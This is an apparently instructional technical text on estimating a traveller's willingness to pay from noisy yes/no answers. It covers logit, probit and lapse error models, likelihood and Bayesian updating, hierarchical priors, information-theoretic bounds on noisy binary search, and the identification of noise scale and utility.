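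The logit and probit models suit a person who is trying to answer correctly but has trouble telling similar options apart. A researcher can easily find false support for these models by fitting utilities to a set of answers and then checking them against the same answers. Even if people answered by tossing a coin, there would tend to be fewer errors where the fitted utilities differed more, because the utilities were chosen to produce this pattern. A fair test uses separate questions for fitting and checking.

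Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran such a test with 103 students. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 pairs of gambles, then looked at 37 other pairs that the student had seen four times each in random order. In 81% of cases, the student made the same choice all four times. Inconsistent choices were more common when the estimated utilities were close, as the logit and probit models predict.

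They also reanalysed a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, who had argued that utility differences explained little of the inconsistency in their data. Agranov and Ortoleva had sorted their gambles into easy and hard pairs, and inconsistency was above 33% for the hard pairs and below 7% for the easy ones. But the expected values differed by at least $15 in every easy pair and by at most $7.25 in every hard one, so the labels already accounted for most of the effect of the utility difference.

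Neither a pure logit nor a pure probit leaves much room for a person who isn't paying attention. The lapse model adds a probability λ that the person answers at random:

P(yes) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−(theta − x)/s)).

If a person answers a fraction λ of questions at random (the lapse rate), half of those answers are right by luck, so the error rate on very easy questions is λ/2. *Psychophysical measurements in children* discusses the same problem in tests of perception and gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which caps accuracy at 97.5%.

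In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's choices between short video clips. They set λ, the chance of a random answer, to 10%, reasoning that raters make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they didn't explain why they chose 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests with simulated respondents, reverses each answer with probability ε. This is the same model with λ = 2ε, so a 5% chance of reversal is equivalent to a 10% chance of a random answer.

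Together, the two sources of error can cause many wrong answers. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates people with a β between 0.1 and 10 and a reversal rate between 0 and 20%. Most of these simulated people err on 15 to 40% of questions, which is similar to the range of 12 to 37% that an earlier study found for human judgements.

A lapse rate is hard to estimate from an adaptive questionnaire because the questions cluster around the indifference point, where a lapse looks like any other error. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes a remedy called catch trials, which are very easy questions mixed in at a fixed rate. The travel assistant, for example, could occasionally ask about $2. People can get even the easiest question on a list wrong because they can't tell the options apart. With an s of $5, that still happens in about 2% of answers at a gap of $20. *Lapses in perceptual decisions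 reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however easy the questions became.

Adding λ to the model and estimating it with everything else doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wichmann and Hill (2001) reported that this made estimates of the threshold and slope, which correspond to theta and β, essentially unbiased. Prins (2012) tried to replicate the result and found systematic biases in both, especially when an adaptive method chose the questions.

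### The likelihood of a series of answers

Once there is a formula for the chance of each answer, the assistant can combine the answers by multiplying. Let Pᵢ be the chance of a yes to question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person said yes and 0 if they said no. The likelihood is the probability of the whole series of answers, seen as a function of the unknowns:

L(theta, s) = ∏ Pᵢ^yᵢ · (1 − Pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ).

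The likelihood is a product with one factor for each question, which is Pᵢ if the answer was yes and 1 − Pᵢ if it was no. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of theta and s that make this product as large as possible. In practice, software maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

In the bisection from the previous section, a mistaken yes to $48 led elimination to place a theta of $41 between $48 and $49. Under the logit model with an s of $5, the six answers are most probable if theta is $44, at 12.2%, compared with 10.4% if it is $41 and 8.3% if it is $48.50. The estimate is therefore $44, which is $3 too high instead of $7 or more. Someone with a theta of $48.50 would quite often have accepted $49 or $50, so the refusals of those prices are evidence against that value even though they are consistent with it.

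The improvement depends on knowing s. If the assistant had to estimate s from the same six answers, the best fit would be an s of zero and a theta between $48 and $49, because a person with that theta who never errs would always give those answers. Maximum likelihood would then make the same mistake as elimination.

The estimate also depends on the error model. Suppose the person answering the fixed list of $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 refuses $10 through inattention but answers everything else correctly. With an s of $5, this slip lowers the logit model's estimate of theta from about $45 to $35. When s is fixed, the logit estimate is the theta at which the expected number of yeses equals the actual number. It therefore doesn't depend on which price the person refused, and a careless no to $10 lowers it as much as a hesitant no to $40.

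If the model assumes a 10% lapse rate, the estimate returns to about $45, because a random answer explains the refusal of $10 better than a low theta does. A constant error rate below one half also keeps the slip from dragging the estimate down. The likelihood is highest for the values that contradict the fewest answers, but here those are all the values between $40 and $50, so there is no single best estimate. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five error models for gambles and concluded that, for predicting choices, the error model may matter far more than the theory of utility.

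Camerer and Harless observed that tests of theories of risky choice usually counted the answers that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Their maximum likelihood method uses both, so a theory loses more support when the deviations are concentrated in a few questions than when they are scattered as random errors would be.

With many unknowns, the search for the maximum can get stuck on a local peak. Chen and Liu estimate a person's utility for each possible prize together with the scale of the errors. They avoid local peaks by writing the problem as a convex program, in which any local optimum is also the best overall. The program stays convex when they add two assumptions from economics, that more money is never worse and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. In their simulations, these assumptions gave better estimates than the answers alone.

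### Updating probabilities by hand

Maximum likelihood gives a single best estimate, whereas Bayes' rule gives every possible value a probability. Statisticians call the starting probabilities the prior and the updated ones the posterior. The calculation is the same as in the previous section, except that the multipliers now come from the logit model and depend on how far the price is from theta.

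Suppose that theta can only be $20, $30, $40, $50 or $60, that these values start out equally likely, and that s is $5. The assistant asks about $35 and gets a yes, which raises the probability of $40 from 20% to 24.4%. It then asks about $45 and gets another yes. Someone with a theta of $40 would accept $45 only 26.9% of the time, so we multiply the probability of $40 by that chance, which gives 24.4% × 0.269 = 6.6%. The same products for all five values add up to 61.9%, and dividing by that total gives $40 a new probability of 6.6/61.9, or 10.6%.

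The table continues with a refusal of $55 and then a refusal of $45, the price that the person accepted earlier.

| After the answer | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yes to $35 | 2% | 9% | 24% | 32% | 33% |
| Yes to $45 | 0.02% | 1% | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| No to $55 | 0.03% | 1% | 19% | 53% | 26% |
| No to $45 | 0.1% | 4% | 46% | 46% | 4% |

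The unexpected yes to $45 more than halves the probability of $40, but later answers raise it again. Elimination would have removed $40 after the second answer and had no values left after the fourth. The contradiction is informative here because someone who accepts $45 once and refuses it once probably has a theta near $45. The two neighbouring values therefore end up equally likely, and the distant ones become unlikely.

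The unexpected yes to $45 cut the probability that theta is $40 by a little over half, but it cut the probability that theta is $20 by 99%, because a person with a theta of $20 would have had to make a much larger error. If the error rate were constant, both probabilities would have fallen by the same proportion.

A grid is impractical for more than a few weights, since ten values for each of six weights make a million combinations. Stanford's chapter uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and replaces the distribution with a normal curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The chapter starts from a normal prior centred on zero, which penalises large weights. The approximation works well for logistic models but can mislead if the posterior has more than one peak. Another option is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of weights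 in proportion to their posterior probability and averages them.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

A prior that treats all values as equally likely wastes information if the assistant has already questioned thousands of other travellers. Hierarchical Bayes uses their answers to build the prior. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, apply it to people's attitudes to risk and delay with a model in three layers:

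1. Each answer follows a logit model, given the person's own parameters. The consistency parameter is the same for everyone.
2. Each person's parameters come from a normal distribution that describes the population.
3. The mean and spread of that distribution are also unknown. They get a vague prior of their own, so that the data largely determine them.

The program estimates all three layers at once. It uses everyone's answers to estimate the population distribution, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger when people have similar preferences and weaker when a person's own answers are more informative.

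Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose travellers' thetas average $25 with a standard deviation of $10. Suppose also that a person's own answers give an estimate with a standard error of $8, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is a weighted average in which the person's own answers have a weight of

10² / (10² + 8²) ≈ 0.61,

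and the population average has the remaining 0.39. A traveller whose answers point to $41 gets an estimate of about $35, and one whose answers point to $60 gets $46.

Across all travellers, the typical error falls from $8 to about $6.20. The roughly 90% of people within about $16 of the average can expect a smaller error than before, while those further out can expect a larger one. For the person with a theta of $60, the estimate is about $14 too low on average. Questioning more people like the average traveller won't change that, but getting more answers from that person will. If those answers bring the standard error down to $4, the weight on the person's own answers rises to 0.86 and the average estimate to about $55.

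A better prior also helps. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues let the population average depend on known characteristics, so the assistant could pull its estimate for a business traveller towards the average for business travellers. If the assistant doesn't know who is travelling on business, a single normal curve will pull the estimates for business and other travellers towards a shared average that may describe hardly anyone. A mixture of several normal curves can represent the groups separately.

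In simulations by Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, hierarchical Bayes had 9 to 31% less error than the mixture when both used the same questions. At each level of accuracy, the reduction was larger when people had similar preferences, which would be expected if it came from borrowing information across people.

The evidence from real respondents is harder to interpret. In an online experiment, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues compared adaptive questions analyzed with hierarchical Bayes to conventional price lists. For risk, answers to 16 adaptive questions predicted what people would pay for eight other gambles significantly better than the lists did. But the lists were designed to let researchers calculate a person's parameters directly from the points where the person switched, so the better predictions could have come from the questions, the estimation method or both. For choices between earlier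 and later payments, the researchers used hierarchical Bayes on both sets of answers, and the adaptive questions and the lists predicted equally well.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying the probabilities of the answers is correct only if the errors are independent. If the person misreads "an hour earlier" as "an hour later" and refuses every price, the assistant treats the six refusals as independent evidence for a low theta, although they all come from one misunderstanding. The posterior is then wrong and far too narrow. Elimination would also fail here, but it wouldn't attach a precise probability to the wrong answer.

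The calculation also requires theta to stay constant. Stanford's chapter notes that tastes drift in practice and suggests giving older answers less weight. Without this correction, if a traveller's theta rises from $41 to $55 halfway through a long questionnaire, the fitted theta will tend to fall between the two. The conflict between the early and late answers will show up as a larger s, so the assistant will mistake one change of mind for careless answering.

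## How much does a noisy answer tell, and how fast can uncertainty shrink?

An answer that may be wrong still carries some information about theta, and Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication gives a way to measure how much. In its terms, the correct answer is a message, the person is a line that sometimes garbles it, and the assistant is the receiver. The measurement gives the smallest number of questions that can locate theta. That number depends less on how often people err than on whether they err more near the indifference point.

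### The capacity of one answer

A bit is the amount of information a correct answer gives when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Six correct answers, each about the middle of the remaining range, give six bits, enough to find which of the 64 one-dollar intervals between $0 and $64 contains theta.

Now suppose each answer is wrong with probability p. Before the person answers a question about the middle, the assistant has one bit of uncertainty about what they will say. Even if it already knew theta, it would still have some uncertainty, because the person might slip. This remainder is the binary entropy,

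H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

and it has nothing to do with theta. Only the rest of the bit does, so an answer gives at most

I(p) = 1 − H(p)

bits. Information theorists call this the capacity of the channel.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed for six bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 11.3 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 15.4 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 32 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 207 |

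An error rate of 11%, the rate implied by the experiment of Spicer and colleagues, halves the information in an answer, from one bit to half a bit. The loss is this large because the assistant doesn't know which answers are wrong. If the person said "don't know" to 11% of the questions and answered the others correctly, an answer would give 0.89 bits on average.

When the error rate p is close to 50%, the capacity is roughly 2.9·(½ − p)², so halving the gap between p and 50% cuts the information from each answer to about a quarter.

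### When every question is equally error-prone

Plain bisection can't collect these bits, because one wrong answer removes theta for good. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method that can in 1974, building on an idea that Horstein had proposed in 1963 for sending messages over noisy lines. Castro and Nowak (2006), in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, explain it as bisection of probability instead of distance:

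1. Start with the same probability for every value of theta.
2. Ask about the median, the price with half of the probability on each side.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the known error rate.
4. Repeat from step 2. At the end, the median is the estimate.

The new part is the choice of question, which lets the search return to prices below one the person has already accepted. Suppose a person has a theta of $41 and errs 15% of the time. They correctly accept $32, which puts 85% of the probability above $32 and moves the median to about $45. They then accept $45 by mistake, so the assistant asks about $53. The person correctly refuses $53, then $48, then $46. The probability that theta is below $45 is now 74%, and the next question is about $39. Plain bisection would never have asked about a price below $45 after the person accepted it.

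Burnashev and Zigangirov's own version keeps to a grid of prices and assumes a somewhat higher error rate than the true one, which makes it easier to analyse. The chance that the estimate is off by more than a share Δ of the range is at most

(1/Δ − 1) · (½ + √(p(1 − p)))ⁿ

after n questions. At a 15% error rate, the chance of missing theta by more than $1 is at most 13% after 40 questions and 0.6% after 60.

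The number of questions still grows only with the logarithm of the precision. At this error rate, each halving of the range takes about 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 questions instead of one. That number stays the same as the range narrows, because a person who always errs 15% of the time answers a question one cent away from theta as reliably as a question $30 away. Narrowing the range from $1 to one cent therefore takes about 17 more questions, compared with seven for a person who never errs.

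Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, give a simple bound for this case. If theta is equally likely to be in any of n positions, their method finds the right one with probability at least 1 − δ after an average of at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(p)

questions. The first term pays for finding the position and the second for being sure of it. For 64 positions and a 5% risk of a wrong result, the bound is 25 questions at an error rate of 10%, 34 at 15% and 71 at 25%.

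Burnashev and Zigangirov's formula has log₂((1 − p)/p) where the newer formula has 3. That term grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, even though a search without errors is just bisection. But the newer formula is smaller only for people who err less than one time in nine. At the 13% error rate found in conjoint surveys, the older formula is still slightly better.

No method can do much better than this. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that, for long searches, the average number of questions must be at least about

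(1 − δ)·log₂ n / I(p) + 2·log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p)·log₂((1 − p)/p)),

and they give a method that achieves it. The 2 in the second term has a simple explanation. To be sure that theta lies between $41 and $42, the assistant has to confirm both that the person would pay $41 and that they would not pay $42. For the travel assistant at a 15% error rate, the formula gives about 20 questions. It is exact only in the limit of very long searches, so for 64 positions it is a rough guide.

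Proofs about adaptive questions are easy to get wrong. Ben-Or and Hassidim (2008) treated answers about prices in a given interval as if they were independent coin tosses. As Dereniowski and colleagues point out, the person must have refused the highest price that such a search reaches, because accepting it would have led to a higher one. The person's errors are independent, but sorting the answers by price and ignoring their order creates a correlation.

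*Noisy Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) extends the method to many dimensions. The assistant starts with a finite list of candidate weight vectors, all equally probable. It then asks the question that divides the candidates' total probability most evenly between the two answers. After the answer, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using an assumed error rate β.

This stalls once one candidate has most of the probability, because almost every question then has a predictable answer. Nowak solves this by finding two neighbouring questions, one with a likely yes and one with a likely no, and picking between them at random. The chance of ending with the wrong candidate is then at most N·e^(−λn), where N is the number of candidates, n the number of questions, and λ depends on the error rates.

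If the travel assistant wants both theta and c, the price of avoiding a change of planes, to within $1, it has 64² = 4,096 candidates. At an error rate of 15% and with the best choice of β, Nowak's formula guarantees a 95% chance of success after about 160 questions. Identifying one candidate takes 12 bits, which 31 answers could in principle provide, so the guarantee is loose. But it grows at the right rate, because each further weight multiplies the number of candidates by 64 and adds a fixed number of questions.

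The guarantee requires β to be higher than every question's true error rate. An assistant that assumes too few errors reacts too strongly to the ones that occur, so overstating the rate is safer. The proof also requires every question's error rate to stay below a fixed limit that is less than 50%.

### When near-ties become coin flips

The logit and probit models break that last condition, because their error rates approach 50% as the price approaches theta. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, a longer paper by Castro and Nowak, describes answers near the boundary as "almost devoid of information". But a search for theta has to ask questions near that boundary.

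The table compares a person whose error rate is always 15% with one whose answers follow a logit model with a noise scale s of $5. In each row, theta is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of the given width, and the assistant asks about the midpoint of that range.

| Width of the range | Bits per answer, constant 15% | Bits per answer, logit with s = $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $64 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
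| $32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| $16 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| $4 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| $1 | 0.39 | 0.0006 |

The logit person is easier to question at first, because most values of theta are far from $32 and for those values the answer is almost always correct. But once the range is $4 wide, the assistant needs about a hundred answers to gain one bit of information.

A better choice of prices can't avoid this problem. Suppose theta is either $41 or $42, and the assistant only has to find out which. The best price to ask about is $41.50. A logit person accepts it 52.5% of the time if theta is $42 and 47.5% of the time if theta is $41. At any other price, the two acceptance rates are even closer together.

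The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well an answer separates two such possibilities. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the true value and its probability under the rival value. In the logit model, it is at most

(gap / s)² / 8

per question, which is 0.005 for a gap of $1. The divergences of successive questions add up, even if each question depends on earlier answers. To name the right value 95% of the time, whichever one it is, the assistant needs a total of at least

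0.95·ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65.

That takes at least 2.65/0.005 = 530 questions. At a constant error rate of 15%, one question at $41.50 has a divergence of 1.21, so the same calculation gives a minimum of three questions.

An assistant that guarantees an error of less than ε dollars must be able to distinguish values 2ε apart, so under the logit model it needs at least 5.3·(s/ε)² questions. When ε is $1, that is 133 questions. Halving ε quadruples the number, whereas under constant noise it adds only two or three questions. The formula gives a minimum because it accounts for just two possible values of theta.

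Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, prove a general result of this kind. They take n coins, sorted by their unknown chances of landing heads, and look for where the chance crosses a target such as 50%. For the travel assistant, each price is a coin and a refusal is heads. Finding a place where the chance is within ε of the target takes on the order of log(n)/ε² tosses, and no method can beat that by more than a constant factor.

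Here ε is a difference in probability, not in dollars. In the logit model with an s of $5, the chance of a refusal changes by about five percentage points per dollar near theta, so $1 corresponds to an ε of about 0.05. The number of questions is still proportional to one over the square of the precision in dollars.

The log(n) factor comes from the worst case in Karp and Kleinberg's proof, in which every coin is almost fair. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) uses a similar example, with M positions and an error rate of ½ − 1/(8M) everywhere, and shows that it requires on the order of M²·log M questions. A person who follows the logit model is easier to learn about, because their answers to questions far from theta are reliable. The assistant gets close to theta quickly and asks most of its questions there.

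In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) work out the constant in front of log(n)/ε². When the target is 50%, the main term of their bound is log₂ n divided by the capacity at an error rate of ½ − ε. For 64 prices and an ε of 0.05, that term is about 830 questions.

Their algorithm first asks questions at the median, treating every coin as if its chance of heads were exactly ½ − ε or ½ + ε. If many coins are closer to fair than that, it may never assign any position enough probability to stand out, but many of its questions will then be at acceptable positions. The algorithm therefore sorts the positions it has visited, takes an evenly spaced sample, and runs a second, less efficient search on this shortlist.

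Constant factors matter a great deal here. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms overtakes simple repetition only when there are more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ positions. In simulations with an ε of 0.1, Gretta and Price's own algorithm needed fewer questions than repetition with about 1,000 or more positions. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions as their algorithm. A list of 64 prices is well below the sizes for which they report an advantage.

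### How much adaptive questions still help

Choosing questions adaptively still helps when answers to near-ties are almost random, but the advantage is smaller. Castro and Nowak describe the noise with a number κ (kappa). Near theta, the chance of a yes differs from 50% by an amount proportional to the distance from theta raised to the power κ − 1. A constant error rate corresponds to κ = 1, because the chance jumps from one side of 50% to the other at theta. The logit and probit curves instead slope through 50%, so they correspond to κ = 2.

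With κ = 2, the error in theta after n questions shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for the best adaptive questions, up to logarithmic factors, and n^(−1/3) for questions spread evenly over the range. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many adaptive questions, or eight times as many evenly spread ones. With κ = 1, the error shrinks exponentially with adaptive questions but only in proportion to 1/n with evenly spread ones.

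The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed questions, because Castro and Nowak assume almost nothing about the curve far from theta. An assistant that knows the curve is logistic can also learn from answers about prices far from theta. A fixed list then achieves the n^(−1/2) rate too, and adaptive questions improve only the constant factor.

If a person hardly cares about a few dollars either way, their curve may be flat around theta, with κ above 2. If κ is 3, halving the error takes 16 times as many questions, even with the best adaptive method. As κ increases further, the advantage of adaptive questions disappears.

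Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small random errors in the inputs smooth out any jump. If a traveller misjudges the cost of each trip by a few random dollars, even a perfectly sharp preference will look like a slope. An experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also points to a slope, since people chose less consistently between close pairs of gambles. The slope, rather than people's careless slips, limits the precision.

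The slow progress matters less for predicting the person's choices. With κ = 2, the extra prediction errors from not knowing theta fall in proportion to 1/n. If the estimate is $1 too high, the assistant makes wrong predictions only for prices in that $1 gap, where the person's answers are close to 50/50.

### Repeating a question and taking the majority

The simplest way to adapt bisection to noise is to ask each question several times. At a constant error rate of 15%, the majority of nine answers is wrong 0.6% of the time. Asking each question nine times over six bisection steps takes 54 questions in total and locates theta correctly 97% of the time.

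The assistant can save questions by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Gu and Xu describe a rule that updates the probability that each answer is the true one and stops when one is likely enough. At a 15% error rate, stopping when one answer leads by three gives a wrong result about 0.5% of the time and takes at most 4.3 questions on average. The whole search then takes about 26 questions and again succeeds 97% of the time. That is fewer than the 34 guaranteed by Dereniowski and colleagues' bound, which has some slack.

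Repeating each question becomes less efficient in longer searches, because every step has to come out right, and the more steps there are, the more reliable each one must be. Karp and Kleinberg calculate that this multiplies the number of questions by a factor on the order of log log n, and Nowak finds a similar increase in many dimensions. The factor grows so slowly that repetition is still reasonable for short searches, as long as the person doesn't just remember and repeat their first answer.

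If errors become more common near theta, repeating questions there quickly becomes impractical. Someone who follows the logit model with an s of $5 and a theta of $41 answers wrongly 45% of the time at $40. The assistant would have to ask about $40 roughly 640 times to make the majority answer as reliable as the majority of nine answers with a 15% error rate. At $41, both answers are equally likely, so repetition doesn't help.

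Ge and colleagues deal with this in the noisy version of their algorithm. It asks each question T times and treats the result in one of two ways:

- If the votes are clearly uneven, it trusts the majority and halves the range.
- If they are close to even, it concludes that the question is near the indifference point, and stops searching along that dimension.

For the travel assistant, if the person accepts $41 about half the time, theta is about $41. The even split, which would have stalled simple majority voting, therefore gives the estimate of theta.

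The number of questions needed is proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer when the utility difference is just at the tolerated error. With m features and a tolerated error of ε in the weights, this difference is ε/√(m − 1). If answers are wrong at a constant rate of 15%, p₀ is 0.85 for any tolerated error, and the factor 1/(p₀ − ½)² is about 8. The next table gives this factor for a single unknown in the logit model with s = $5.

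| Tolerated error in theta | p₀ | 1/(p₀ − ½)² |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.731 | 19 |
| $1 | 0.550 | 403 |
| $0.50 | 0.525 | 1,603 |
| $0.10 | 0.505 | 40,003 |

These factors still have to be multiplied by a constant and by a term for the desired confidence. For a tolerated error of $1 and a 95% chance of success, the proof by Ge and colleagues requires more than 7,000 repetitions of each question. The proof overestimates the number needed. When the chance of a wrong answer is a constant 15%, it requires about 150 repetitions, although nine are enough. But even a much tighter analysis would require hundreds for the $1 error. Ge and colleagues call the algorithm sample-efficient because the number of questions grows only polynomially as the tolerated error shrinks, but this doesn't mean a traveller would be willing to answer that many.

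They also point out that this kind of noise can be useful. Suppose the assistant can ask only about $32. A person who never errs and has a theta above 32 says yes every time, so the assistant learns only that theta is above 32. In the logit model with an s of $5, a person with a theta of 41 says yes 86% of the time and one with a theta of 50 says yes 97% of the time. If the assistant knows s, it can work out theta from the frequency of yeses, because people with stronger preferences err less often.

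### Taking the most informative question each time

Asking at the median is a greedy strategy, because it maximises the information from the next answer without planning further ahead. Greedy strategies can fail if a less informative question now would allow better ones later. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves that this can't happen under certain conditions. It measures uncertainty about the weights by the entropy of the posterior, in bits, and allows two or more options per question.

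The main condition on the noise is that the person's answer may depend on which option they truly prefer, but not on how strongly they prefer it or on their earlier answers. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia assume a constant error rate, which meets this condition.

Under this assumption, no question can reduce the entropy by more than the channel capacity on average. The capacity is the same at every step, so K questions can reduce the entropy by at most K times the capacity on average. If the assistant can design options freely, it can always find a two-option question that reduces the entropy by the full capacity on average, whatever the earlier answers were. It never has to accept less information now to gain more later, so the greedy strategy is optimal for any number of questions.

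When a question has two options with equal error rates, the best question divides the probability evenly between them. If errors go mostly one way, the best division shifts. For example, suppose a person is asked whether they would accept a price, and 20% of the time they click "no" without reading the question but otherwise answer correctly. The best price to ask about is then one they have about a 44% chance of truly accepting, although asking about a price with a 50% chance loses only about 1% of the information.

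An assistant that has to choose from real flights may not find an even division. Pallone and colleagues show that the loss of information grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best division, so small deviations lose little. At a 15% error rate, a 60/40 split loses about 4% of the information, a 70/30 split 15% and a 90/10 split 61%.

When there are several weights, low entropy doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, just as a polyhedron with a small volume can still be long. Pallone and colleagues also study how often the fitted weights would predict the wrong choice. They prove a lower limit on this error rate that depends on the remaining entropy. In their simulations, the greedy entropy strategy did about as well as one that minimises prediction error directly, and it needed much less computation.

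The logit model doesn't satisfy the noise condition. Travellers with thetas of $41 and $60 would both truly accept a price of $40, but the first refuses it 45% of the time and the second about 2% of the time. Asking the most informative question may still be a good rule here, but the proof that it is optimal doesn't apply. The information per question also falls as the range of possible thetas narrows.

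### What happens to certainty

Any answer might be an error, so no finite number of answers can completely rule out a value of theta. Theta is still identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine it. If the assistant keeps asking suitable questions, its estimate converges to the true value under either kind of noise.

Theta is still identified under either kind of noise, meaning that unlimited data would determine it. If the assistant keeps asking suitable questions, its estimate converges to the true value.

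High confidence can require few questions, even though certainty is impossible. In the lower bound by Gu and Xu, the term with log(1/δ) grows without limit, but slowly, as the tolerated risk δ of a wrong result goes to zero. Cutting that risk to a tenth takes about four more questions at a constant error rate of 15%, and about 230 more at 45%.

A statement such as "within $1, with 95% probability" can describe the posterior given this person's answers, which depends on the prior and the error model being right. It can also describe how often the procedure succeeds over many questionnaires. Gretta and Price show how weak this second kind of guarantee can be with an algorithm they call "silly". With probability almost δ, it gives a wrong answer without asking any questions. Otherwise, it runs their normal search with a stricter limit on errors. This reduces the average number of questions by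 a fraction of nearly δ and still meets the guarantee.

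## Can the noise level be told apart from the strength of a preference?

The travel assistant has so far measured everything in dollars by fixing the weight of a dollar at 1. To see what this convention leaves out, let an hour saved be worth *a* units of utility to the person and a dollar *b* units, and let σ be the noise scale in the same units. The logit model then becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·x)/σ)).

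Multiplying a, b and σ by the same positive number leaves the chance of a yes unchanged at every price. A person with a = 41, b = 1 and σ = 5 therefore answers just like a person with a = 410, b = 10 and σ = 50. The second person may care ten times as much about time and money and be ten times as erratic, but no number of questions would reveal it.

The answers do determine the ratios a/σ and b/σ, which are enough to work out

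theta = a/b and s = σ/b.

Theta and the noise scale in dollars are therefore both identified. What remains unknown is how much the person cares in any absolute sense.

This matters when comparing people. If one traveller has an s of $5 and another has an s of $10, the second may be twice as erratic, or the two may be equally erratic but a dollar matters half as much to the second, perhaps because that traveller is richer. Their answers would look the same in both cases.

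### Choosing the unit

A normalisation is a convention that picks one set of numbers out of all those that predict the same answers. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) fixes the noise scale, usually at 1, and estimates only the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the weights add up to 1 and estimates the noise scale. The table applies each convention to the traveller with a theta of $41 and an s of $5.

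| Convention | Weight of an hour | Weight of a dollar | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar has weight 1 | 41 | 1 | 5 |
| The noise scale is 1 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The weights add up to 1 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.119 |

An hour is worth 41 times as much as a dollar in every row. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise points out, for choices by AI systems, that multiplying all the fitted coefficients by a positive number leaves their ratio unchanged.

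A normalisation can't make up for questions that are too similar. Suppose the assistant only ever asks about $32 and gets a yes 86% of the time. Theta is 1.8·s above $32, so it could be $41 with an s of $5 or $50 with an s of $10. Asking about a second price separates the two cases, because a person with the lower theta would accept $45 31% of the time and a person with the higher theta 62% of the time. *The Missing Coefficients* explains that with several weights, the differences between the options have to cover every direction in the space of weights.

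### Estimating a whole utility curve

Chen and Liu face the same problem with a curve, u(y), instead of a single number. It gives the utility of winning y dollars, for prizes from $0 to $100,000. They normalise it by setting u(0) = 0 and u(100,000) = 1.

Their program first estimates the ratio u/σ. Utility u is fixed at 0 for nothing and 1 for the top prize of $100,000, so the ratio at the top prize is 1/σ. This gives σ, and multiplying the ratio by σ gives u. The separation depends on these fixed values, because the answers alone determine only the ratio. This is consistent with Chen and Liu's statement that u and σ are "not separately identifiable" from choices. An estimated σ of 10 therefore means that the noise scale is ten times the difference in utility between $100,000 and nothing.

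*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also fixes the endpoints. It shows that, when the expected utilities are known, identifying the consistency parameter also requires at least one question whose options aren't equally good. Otherwise the person chooses each option with probability one half, however consistent they are.

Chen and Liu's error bound applies to the ratio u/σ. Suppose the questions involve N different amounts of money, counting the two endpoints, and the person gives K answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors at these amounts) is at most

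(2 / (ω·√λ)) · √((N − 1 + 2·√((N − 1)·ln(1/δ)) + 2·ln(1/δ)) / K).

Here λ measures how well the questions cover the direction they cover worst, and ω = 1/(2 + 2·exp(2c)), where c is the largest value that the program allows for 1/σ. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the bound if N and λ stay the same. If the questions miss a direction entirely, λ is zero and the error may never disappear.

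The bound gives a useful rate, but its value is too large to be useful. Chen and Liu set c to 100 in their simulations, which makes 1/ω about 10⁸⁷. Knowing only that 1/σ lies between 0 and 100 gives a far tighter limit.

The simulated person has a σ of 10, so they would choose a certain $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Asked the same question twice, they would give the same answer barely more than half the time, far less often than real people do.

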